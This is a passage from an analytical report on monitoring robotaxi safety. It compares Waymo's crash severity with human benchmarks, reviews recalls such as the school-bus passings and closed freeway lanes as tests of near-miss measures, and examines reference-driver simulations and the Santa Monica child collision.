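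For near-miss monitoring, it matters which driver has to prevent the crash. When a car comes up fast behind a Waymo, a human has to brake, so the crash-to-conflict ratio for human drivers may be roughly right if people react to a robotaxi's braking as they do to any other car's. When the Waymo is closing on something, its software has to brake, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio. Pooling the two kinds of conflict would combine cases where the human ratio may hold with cases where it probably doesn't.

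### How often an injury crash is serious

Serious injuries and deaths occur in 58 of the benchmark's 1,023 injury crashes (5.7%) and in 3 of Waymo's 182 (1.6%). With only three such crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number in a fleet like Waymo's runs from 0.6 to 8.8. That is 0.3% to 4.8% of Waymo's injury crashes, and 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark.

Even the top of that range is below the share for human drivers. If Waymo's injury crashes were as severe as those of human drivers, we would expect about 10 of the 182 to be serious, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be under 1%.

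Waymo raised the human injury count to allow for unreported crashes but left the serious count alone. This uneven correction probably doesn't create a false difference. If the police also miss some serious crashes, the true human share is higher than 5.7%, and the gap is wider. Correcting both counts by the same 32% would raise the human share to 8.3%.

Waymo's injury count could be too inclusive because it includes any alleged injury. But for Waymo's share to reach 5.7%, about 130 of its 182 injury crashes would have to be of a kind that the human figures leave out. Airbag counts provide another check, because neither the airbag benchmark nor the serious-injury benchmark is corrected. Human drivers have 13 serious crashes for every 100 airbag crashes, and Waymo has about four.

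A bigger weakness is that some serious cases may be missing, because Waymo marks the severity as unknown when it hasn't yet obtained a police report. If two of those cases turned out to be serious, the total would be five. There would be about a 6% chance of seeing five or fewer if Waymo's share matched the human share.

Two of the three serious cases are presumably the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe described earlier. That would leave one crash with a serious injury and two with a death, whereas a severity pyramid has more serious injuries than deaths. The reversal may well be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the low share of serious crashes as evidence about deaths.

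The share of crashes that injure anyone is also lower for robotaxis, partly because many robotaxis are empty when they crash. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample. Jang found injuries in 14% of crashes with an empty self-driving car, 44% of those with someone inside and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. The share of crashes with injuries would therefore change if Waymo filled more of its seats, even with the same software.

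Empty cars can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, though. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

### What this does to a human ratio

An analyst who applied the human severity ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would expect about ten serious ones, but there were three. A similar error can arise when estimating injury crashes from near-miss measures, because these work best for rear-end conflicts. Suppose a monitor tracked front-to-rear injury crashes perfectly and showed a 48% drop. Applying that reduction to all injury crashes would give an estimate of about 530 over Waymo's mileage, nearly three times the true number.

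In both cases the human ratio overstates the harm. A regulator might accept an error in that direction, but future errors may not run the same way. These ratios reflect the faults that Waymo's cars have had so far. A new fault that caused crashes with pedestrians could increase serious injuries without changing the number of rear-end near misses.

The crash records show that one overall crash-to-conflict ratio taken from human drivers can't be assumed to apply to Waymo's fleet. They don't prove that the ratio has changed within any one type of conflict. Waymo's intersection crashes may have fallen by 96% because its cars get into 96% fewer intersection conflicts, because they avoid crashing in more of them, or both. Only a count of the conflicts could show which explanation is right.

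### Whose mistakes these are

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, including 24 while it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 more crashes, someone hit the Waymo from a different direction. The review found fault mixed or unclear in only four crashes, and concluded that Waymo's mistakes usually involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

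The reviewers relied on descriptions that Waymo wrote. Jang measured how much this matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car did the striking, but the language model, reading the company's description, agreed in only seven. Human readers may do better, but they are reading the same text.

Teoh and colleagues, also working from the descriptions, judged that Waymo was or may have been the main contributor to 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. Insurance claims offer some evidence that doesn't depend on how Waymo describes its crashes. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that found 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Liability claims are made when someone holds Waymo responsible, so these figures suggest that its advantage over human drivers is larger for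 crashes its cars cause than for all crashes they are involved in.

I think the reading is mostly right, but it can make the software look more passive than it is. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, Jang found that the self-driving car was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. Some of those self-driving cars had stopped sensibly, but others had probably stopped where no taxi driver would. Waymo's count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when two other vehicles collide while getting around a stopped Waymo. Police data on human drivers leave out the same kind of crash, so the comparison is fair, but the omission helps a driver more if that driver often stops in awkward places.

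Separating the crashes by role would make them much more useful for monitoring. At a rate of ten crashes per 50 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about ten in three months, or about 20 if the software got worse and the true rate doubled. If the rate hadn't changed, 20 or more would occur in fewer than one in 200 quarters. So even without near-miss data, somebody who sorted the reports promptly could probably notice a doubling in Waymo's own police-reportable crashes within a few months. A near-miss monitor is worth the trouble only if it detects a doubling sooner or catches smaller changes.

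Minor crashes are now harder to use as early indicators of harm. Waymo's release notes (2025) explain that, since June 2025, companies need not report a crash with no injuries and under $1,000 of damage if another vehicle hit theirs, but must still report it if their vehicle did the hitting. This is useful for finding faults, but the least severe crashes in the record no longer have comparable data for human drivers, and Waymo has stopped making that comparison.

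### Other fleets

Everything above about crash rates concerns Waymo, the only US operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

Limited data suggest that Waymo's ratios may not apply to other companies. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample. T-bone crashes made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's, while front-to-rear crashes made up 17% of Cruise's and 30% of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues thought that Cruise was or may have been the main contributor to 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few Cruise crashes, these differences could be due to chance, and the two companies also drove in different places.

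Jang's result for rear-end crashes hardly changes when Waymo is excluded. The other operators' cars rear-ended another vehicle 0.14 times for every time they were rear-ended, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0 to 0.45.

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, according to Understanding AI. The company blacks out the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't tell what happened or who hit whom. Zoox reported five injury crashes over the same seven months, including some with a test driver on board. Without mileage figures, neither count shows whether the cars are safer than Waymo's.

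Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about self-driving car crashes.

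## Recalls and investigations as a test of near-miss monitoring

Recalls and official investigations show how particular faults came about, often with dates for the first sign of trouble and the fix. Each can therefore serve as a test: which measure would have given warning of the fault, who could have computed it, and how early? (In the US, a recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect. For robotaxis the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where the cars drive.)

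The table sorts nine faults by the kind of warning that was possible. Some entries are judgements, because no company has published the near-miss data needed to check them.

| Fault | Kind of warning | Measure | Who could have computed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car failed to predict a pedestrian's path (2018) | Proximity | TTC from replayed sensor data | Uber |
| Cruise cars encroached on pedestrians in crosswalks (2023) | Proximity | PET | Cruise, or anyone with a street camera |
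| Waymo car lost sight of an officer directing traffic (2026) | Proximity | PET with crossing traffic | Waymo |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses (2025–26) | Rule violations | Illegal passings | Waymo and school districts |
| Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes (2026) | Rule violations | Closures entered | Waymo |
| Waymo cars stopped in a power cut (2025) | System failures | Waiting time for remote help | Waymo |
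| Pony.ai software shut itself down (2021) | System failures | False alarms in self-checks | Pony.ai |
| Cruise car dragged a pedestrian (2023) | None known | | |
| Waymo car drove into a flooded road (2026) | None known | | |

### Faults that proximity measures could reveal

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and after each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver was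 looking away from the road.

Neither Herzberg nor the car changed course much, so the true TTC was close to the time remaining before impact. When the car first detected her, it was travelling at about 44 mph (19.7 m/s) and its DRAC was only 1.8 m/s². With 1.2 seconds left, its DRAC was about 8 m/s², roughly the hardest an ordinary car can brake.

A monitor that relied on the software's own predictions would have missed most of this conflict, because the software didn't predict that the two paths would cross. An engineer who replayed the sensor data and joined the detections into one track could have found the conflict several seconds earlier in the recording. The same fault should have affected other people crossing away from a crosswalk, since the NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for them. Whenever a safety driver braked for such a person, the log would have contained an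 encounter worth replaying to see what would have happened if the driver hadn't braked. Nobody has shown that Uber's logs contained such encounters, but near misses plausibly would have given warning. Earlier crashes gave little, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that the NTSB counted with Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the Uber.

Events without contact did play a part in a federal investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. NHTSA cited two crashes, and also two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. A street camera could have measured a PET for each encroachment, provided that the car drove on instead of stopping to wait. Still, these were complaints from the public rather than the output of a monitor, and the recall that Cruise filed during the investigation was for a different fault, in what its cars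 did after a collision. (A hard-braking count is the obvious measure for a later Cruise recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, because the fault was unexpected braking.)

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a third, more recent case. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed a recall about two weeks later.

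If the car lost sight of the officer but could still detect the crossing traffic, its own tracks would have contained the data needed to calculate PET. As with undetected pedestrians, any earlier mistakes of this kind should have left some short PETs. But Waymo would have had to look separately at intersections where police were directing traffic, because a few extra cases would not stand out among all the other close passes in a city.

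### Stopped school buses

The most useful chronology is Waymo's account of its school-bus fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Then a software release dated August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes treated itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

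| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's field monitoring identified |
| 25 September | First of 12 police citations that Waymo linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

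In this case, a count of rule violations gave warning of the fault quickly. The first known event came about a week after the wide deployment, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate of passings and traced it to the fault. No collision had occurred by the time of the filing, so a crash count would have given no warning.

A general near-miss count would have done little better. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimates that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, or about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the wide deployment and the end of the repair. At the invented rate used earlier, one near miss per 10,000 miles, the fleet would have had about 1,800 near misses, with chance variation of about 42 either way. Even if all 12 cited passings had also been near misses,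 they would have been too few to distinguish from chance variation in the total.

Most of the school bus passings probably weren't near misses. Passing a school bus is dangerous because a child may step out, but usually no child does. Waymo also argued that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. TTC or PET would have registered only the passings in which a child was close to the car's path. Austin's school district recorded at least one such case, in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

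The district could gather this evidence without Waymo's help. Its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and by late January 2026 it had documented 23 passings (Education Week, 2026). Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. NHTSA opened its investigation after a single media report about a bus in Atlanta, reasoning that with so much driving every week, there had probably been other incidents.

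The cameras also tested the repair. Passings in Austin continued after the recall, and one of them had a cause the repair hadn't addressed. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo stopped for a bus on 12 January, and a remote assistant in Michigan was prompted to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while students were boarding. An engineer who checked only whether the original software fault was gone could have declared the repair a success, whereas a count of passings includes them whatever their cause.

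On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district had reported more than nine months earlier that the violations were continuing. Federal investigators already knew of the problem, since the NTSB had opened its own investigation in January, so the delay for this fault was in deciding how to respond to the count of violations.

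Counts of passings are also flawed because they rise when schools reopen and when the fleet grows. Passings per encounter with a stopped bus is the more useful measure, but only Waymo could calculate it for its whole fleet. The counts also need to be compared with those for human drivers. On 12 January, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, four of them before the Waymo did. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't include the rates.

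### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 after some drove at speed into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

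Proximity measures would probably have missed most of these entries. A car alone in a closed lane isn't on a collision course with anyone, so it has no TTC. If it passes workers standing beside the lane, there is no PET either, because their paths don't cross. An analyst could measure the distance to the cones or parked equipment, but most near-miss studies count only encounters between road users.

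A count of the closures that Waymo's cars entered gave more than five weeks' warning of the May events. In response, Waymo began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April, restricted freeway driving and then made changes meant to improve how the cars handled closures. These changes evidently didn't cover whatever happened in the Bay Area. After the May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

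*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that after the update, Waymo had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cited repeated entries into zones where workers and equipment were present, and an incident in which a Waymo seemed to try to get around a police traffic break. Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles, without a final remedy.

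It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the June update helped. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, because cars running the same software responded the same way to the same kind of closure. Treating them as 13 independent events would make the rate look much more certain than it is. A better measure would be the share of closures the fleet met that at least one car entered, but Waymo hasn't published how many closures its fleet met. Eleven incidents in 40 days could mean that the update failed, or that it worked most of the time while the fleet drove past far more closures.

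### A power cut and a rounding error

In December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait.

A stopped car isn't closing on anything, so the failure wouldn't have appeared in its TTC to anything ahead. Other drivers might have had near misses while getting around it, but only after the failure had begun. Complaints about stopped robotaxis had begun years earlier. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority described emergency calls about self-driving cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. The DMV learned of such stops only from social media and news reports, according to the California State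 Assembly.

An average rate of stops would still have been a poor guide to the power cut. Suppose each of 800 cars spends one minute a day stuck in a lane (both figures are invented). On average, fewer than one car is stuck at any moment, and if the stops were independent, the chance of finding ten stuck at once would be below one in a billion. In a power cut they aren't independent, because every car nearby faces dark traffic lights and needs help from the same staff. The times its cars spent waiting for an answer could have warned Waymo, particularly if it had tracked how they grew on busy days or had staged a surge of requests as a test.

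The Pony.ai crash involved no other road user. In October 2021, one of the company's test cars in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its self-driving software shutting down. A software check on the car's estimated location could wrongly flag a harmless rounding discrepancy as a real error. NHTSA described a combination of rare errors, and the recall covered three vehicles.

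The car had presumably been driving normally until the shutdown, so there may have been no earlier near miss. TTC to the divider would have begun to fall only in those last 2.5 seconds, which might help a safety driver but is useless for finding a fault in a fleet. Any earlier false alarms would have been a warning, though three cars would have had few chances to produce them. Pony.ai's engineers could also have recorded the size of the discrepancy at every check to see whether harmless ones were coming close to the limit. This is the same idea as a near miss, but with the margin measured inside the software instead of on the road.

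### Faults with no known warning

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Until the impact, the software had correctly tracked both her and the car that hit her, according to the engineering consultants Exponent, whose findings appear in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It then classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. It had also lost the woman's location and misjudged the car's own position, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. (Cruise commissioned the investigation, and even critics such as Koopman (2024) have had to work largely from its published reports.)

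Near-miss monitoring cannot cover the dragging, because near misses don't show what a car will do after it hits somebody. Extreme value estimates also cover events only up to the collision. A perfect monitor might have recorded a very short TTC just before the first impact, but the software was handling that part of the encounter correctly.

Cruise might have learned something from its earlier minor crashes by comparing where the software recorded each impact on the car with the damage or the video. Repeated errors would have been a reason to review the decision to pull over. But the fault occurred only under an unusual combination of conditions, including a person low on the ground in front of the car, and nothing in the official findings shows that the earlier crashes contained a warning.

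Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected systems. In a fleet that size, such a fault could stay hidden for a long time. At the same rate, Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would have such a crash once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

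Waymo's flooded-road recall fits this group less clearly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive the same day, and four days later decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists only that incident.

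No measure of proximity between road users could have warned of this failure, because the hazard was the flooded road. But the car did detect the water, so Waymo's logs may contain earlier cases in which cars slowed for shallower water and drove through it without harm. Searching the logs for every time a car entered water it had classified as possibly impassable might have exposed the fault before the flood.

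### How much harm the blind spots let through

Proximity measures gave a possible warning of three of the nine faults, but that isn't a success rate for near-miss monitoring, because faults enter the public record mainly when something has gone wrong. If an operator notices a rise in near misses, finds the cause and corrects it in the next software release, there may never be a recall or an investigation to study. The sample therefore leaves out many cases where near-miss monitoring would have worked best.

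Recalls and investigations are also more likely to involve faults that outsiders can easily see. School buses carry cameras, and police officers notice a car that tries to get past their roadblock. A robotaxi that regularly passes too close to cyclists might attract less attention. Some investigations begin without a known fault, such as the one NHTSA opened after a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV.

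The absence of collisions in the school-bus and closed-lane cases is weak evidence of how dangerous those faults were. Austin and Atlanta together recorded 29 passings of school buses. If each carried the same independent chance of a collision, 29 without one would rule out only chances above about 10%, at 95% confidence. The 24 known incidents in closed freeway lanes rule out only chances above about 12%, and even that limit is too low because so many of them happened together. A 1% chance per incident of killing a child or a road worker would be intolerable, but records this short would usually include no such death.

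Waymo's injury crashes are better evidence of where harm has occurred so far. Nearly two thirds of them were front-to-rear, intersection or side-contact crashes between vehicles, which TTC and PET can at least describe. A new fault could change that share within weeks.

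## Simulated comparisons with a reference driver

A near-miss count shows how often a fleet comes close to crashing, but not whether a good human driver would have done better in the same position or how serious the injuries would have been. Analysts use counterfactual simulation to estimate both. They replay a real conflict on a computer with a model driver in place of the real one, and calculate whether that driver would have crashed and at what speed. This is the causal approach described earlier, applied to one event at a time. Waymo tests its software this way, and in January 2026 it publicly cited such a simulation after one of its cars hit a child.

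### From a recorded conflict to an injury risk

The analyst first reconstructs where everyone was at each moment and what each of them could see. The simulation then replays the other road user's recorded movements while the model driver controls the car.

Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v$ and is a distance $D$ from the point of impact when the hazard appears. The driver reacts after $t$ seconds and then brakes at a constant rate $a$. The car covers $vt$ before it starts to slow, so its speed at impact is

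$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)}$$

If the quantity under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

In this example, a van pulls out and stops across the road, 25 m ahead of a car driving at 15 m/s (34 mph) that can brake at 8 m/s². The reaction times below are standard values that Marc Green proposed in 2000. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) criticise them in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*.

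| Event, in Green's scheme | Reaction time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.7 s | Stops 0.4 m short |
| Unexpected | 1.25 s | Hits the van at 25 mph |
| Surprise intrusion | 1.5 s | Hits the van at 30 mph |

The choice of reference driver therefore makes the difference between a clean stop and a bad crash.

The last step converts impact speed into a probability of serious injury, usually with a logistic curve:

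$$P(\text{serious injury}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta v_{\text{impact}})}}$$

Researchers estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from past crashes, separately for each kind of road user. For US pedestrians, Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated the risk of severe injury at 10% for an impact at 16 mph, 25% at 23 mph and 50% at 31 mph. Adding up these probabilities over a fleet's conflicts gives an expected number of serious injuries, so the worst conflicts count for more than the mild ones.

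Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied the procedure to ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They all work for Waymo, which first released the study in 2022. They replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software. The software still ended up in a conflict started by someone else in 16 cases, excluding those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. It avoided a crash in 12 of the 16 cases, compared with 10 for a model of an attentive human. The software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and the model 84%, so the model left more than twice as much risk.

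Two crashes out of 16 is a small difference. The injury figures also depend heavily on one case, in which the model did not reduce the severity at all. If all 16 cases began with the same risk, that case alone accounts for about 6 of the 16 percentage points of injury risk that remained with the model.

Other simulations estimate what the car would have done if its safety driver hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reports 47 contacts, 29 of which happened only in these simulations. A driverless fleet has no takeovers to simulate, so the comparison with a reference driver matters more now than it did in 2020.

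### Choosing the driver

Waymo's model of an attentive human driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, dozing or looking at a phone, and Scanlon and colleagues concede that no real driver is so consistent. NIEON is therefore a demanding standard for reactions, but it sets no standard for driving before the conflict, because the model starts with the speed and position of the car under test. If the software drives too fast past a blind corner, the simulated human does too. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to separate skill at escaping conflicts from skill at staying out of them.

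UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, uses a "competent and careful" human driver instead. Its model for cut-ins is a short list of fixed numbers. Once the other car has strayed 0.375 m from its normal position in the lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). The original 2020 text also sets a limit in terms of TTC. When a slower car cuts in, the system has to avoid a crash if the TTC is above

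$$\frac{\Delta v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is about 1.2 seconds. A regulator can check such a rule with a calculator, which is an advantage over a complicated model that a company runs on its own computers.

Fixed reaction times describe real drivers poorly. Engström and colleagues cite an analysis of experiments in which the car ahead braked. The average response time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds across experiments, and the time gap between the cars explained 88% of that variation, with drivers responding sooner when the gap was shorter.

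It is also hard to say when to start timing the driver's response. Suppose a car approaches on a side road at a steady speed and fails to give way. The driver on the main road could see it all along but expected it to slow down. Engström and colleagues therefore start timing when events begin to contradict the driver's expectations. In their model, the driver acts once enough of this "surprise" has built up. For the 2022 version, people followed written rules to mark where the surprise began in each recording, and the team fitted the model to crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) then proposed measures of surprise that a computer can calculate.

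### The newer model

In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. ReD also models how the person would choose between braking and swerving, and how they would change their plan as the situation develops. ReD needs no human annotation, so Waymo could run it on thousands of conflicts.

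In one simulation from *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a simulated driver is following another car at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind, when that car brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, because it can't perceive small changes in how large the car ahead looks. It takes another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to abandon its plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake. The total of 1.4 seconds would be shorter with a smaller gap.

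Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in driving simulators. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) had steered an oncoming car into the participants' lane at one of three angles. Most people escaped when the angle was steep or shallow but crashed when it was in between, probably because they couldn't tell which side would be clear. The model showed the same pattern, crashing in 82% of runs at the middle angle. Schumann's team had tuned it by hand to match these participants, so a Canadian junction experiment that they hadn't used for tuning is a better test. In that experiment, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

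This is good evidence that the model behaves like a person, at least in a simulator. Waymo makes a different claim when it calls the model a "careful, competent human driver benchmark". When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many possible plans, its crash rate at the middle angle fell from 82% to 52%. The original model is closer to what people do, but a regulator could reasonably demand the version that considers more plans.

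Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can examine the model. They would still need the company's recordings to check the model's result for a particular conflict.

### Safe-distance rules

A different approach is to set rules for staying out of trouble and count how often a car breaks them. The best known are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

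$$d_{\min} = v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a\rho)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader. The formula assumes that the leader suddenly brakes at $b_L$, the hardest it can. The follower keeps accelerating at $a$ for a response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_F$.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with $\rho$ at 0.5 seconds, $a$ at 2 m/s², $b_F$ at 4 m/s² and $b_L$ at 8 m/s². Then

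$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ m}$$

If the real gap is 20 m, the follower is in breach, although the cars are not closing and have no TTC. With the same settings, a car rolling up to a stationary queue has a low TTC without a breach:

| Situation | Gap | TTC | Gap required | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following at 20 m/s, leader also at 20 m/s | 20 m | None | 40 m | Yes |
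| Rolling up to a queue at 2 m/s | 3 m | 1.5 s | 2.4 m | No |
| Approaching a queue at 30 m/s | 45 m | 1.5 s | 135 m | Yes |

TTC shows how soon two cars will collide if nothing changes, while an RSS breach means that the follower might not be able to stop in time if the leader brakes hard. Luo and colleagues point out that TTC becomes a safety judgement only once someone decides how many seconds are enough. In RSS, that judgement depends on four settings, which matter just as much as a TTC threshold. Changing the follower's braking setting from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the required gap in the first example from 40 m to 22 m.

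IEEE 2846, a technical standard from 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions, so two operators could both comply and still report very different numbers of breaches for identical driving.

A breach isn't necessarily the follower's fault. In the Waymo clips that Alhuraish and colleagues studied, the median gap when another vehicle cut in was 7.6 m. At the median speeds, RSS with these settings requires about 16 m, so a typical cut-in would put the Waymo in breach at once. Under RSS, the car should then brake until it has restored the required gap. A monitor would learn more from whether the car did so than from the number of breaches.

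### The Santa Monica collision

RSS also calls for caution where a car can't see far, and this kind of caution is central to judging Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo dropped off a passenger at an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January. Now empty, it turned left and drove north at 17 mph. A nine-year-old got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

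Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo gives no reaction time or braking rate for either driver. The peer review covered the model but not this use of it, and the NTSB's account gives no impact speed.

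The claim is plausible because a small difference in timing would explain it. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the difference between 6 mph and 14 mph corresponds to about 2 m of extra travel before braking, or a quarter of a second at 17 mph. Software that monitors every direction could easily react that much sooner than a person.

But both drivers in the comparison approach at 17 mph. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened a federal investigation, raises the question of whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* describes the issue as whether 17 mph was a responsible speed there, whatever the posted limit. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

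Impact speed depends strongly on approach speed. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount in each metre. A car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact could therefore have stopped in the same distance from any speed below $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2}$, or about 16 mph. The next table assumes that the child appeared at the same distance from the car each time, that both drivers brake at 8 m/s² and that the human takes 0.8 seconds to react.

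| Approach speed | Waymo's impact speed | Attentive human's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph (Waymo's figure) | 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

On these assumptions, an attentive human approaching at 12 mph would have done better than the Waymo did at 17 mph. NIEON can't show whether a careful human would have chosen 12 mph, because the model uses the Waymo's approach speed.

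In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco defends the Waymo. He says that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the child more. He is probably right about typical drivers, but a careful parent who knew the street might well have done better than the Waymo.

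ReD might eventually help, because Waymo says it can model how a driver anticipates risks. But Schumann and colleagues tested the model only against other vehicles. They leave two features of the Santa Monica case largely to future work: pedestrians stepping into the road and road users hidden behind objects.

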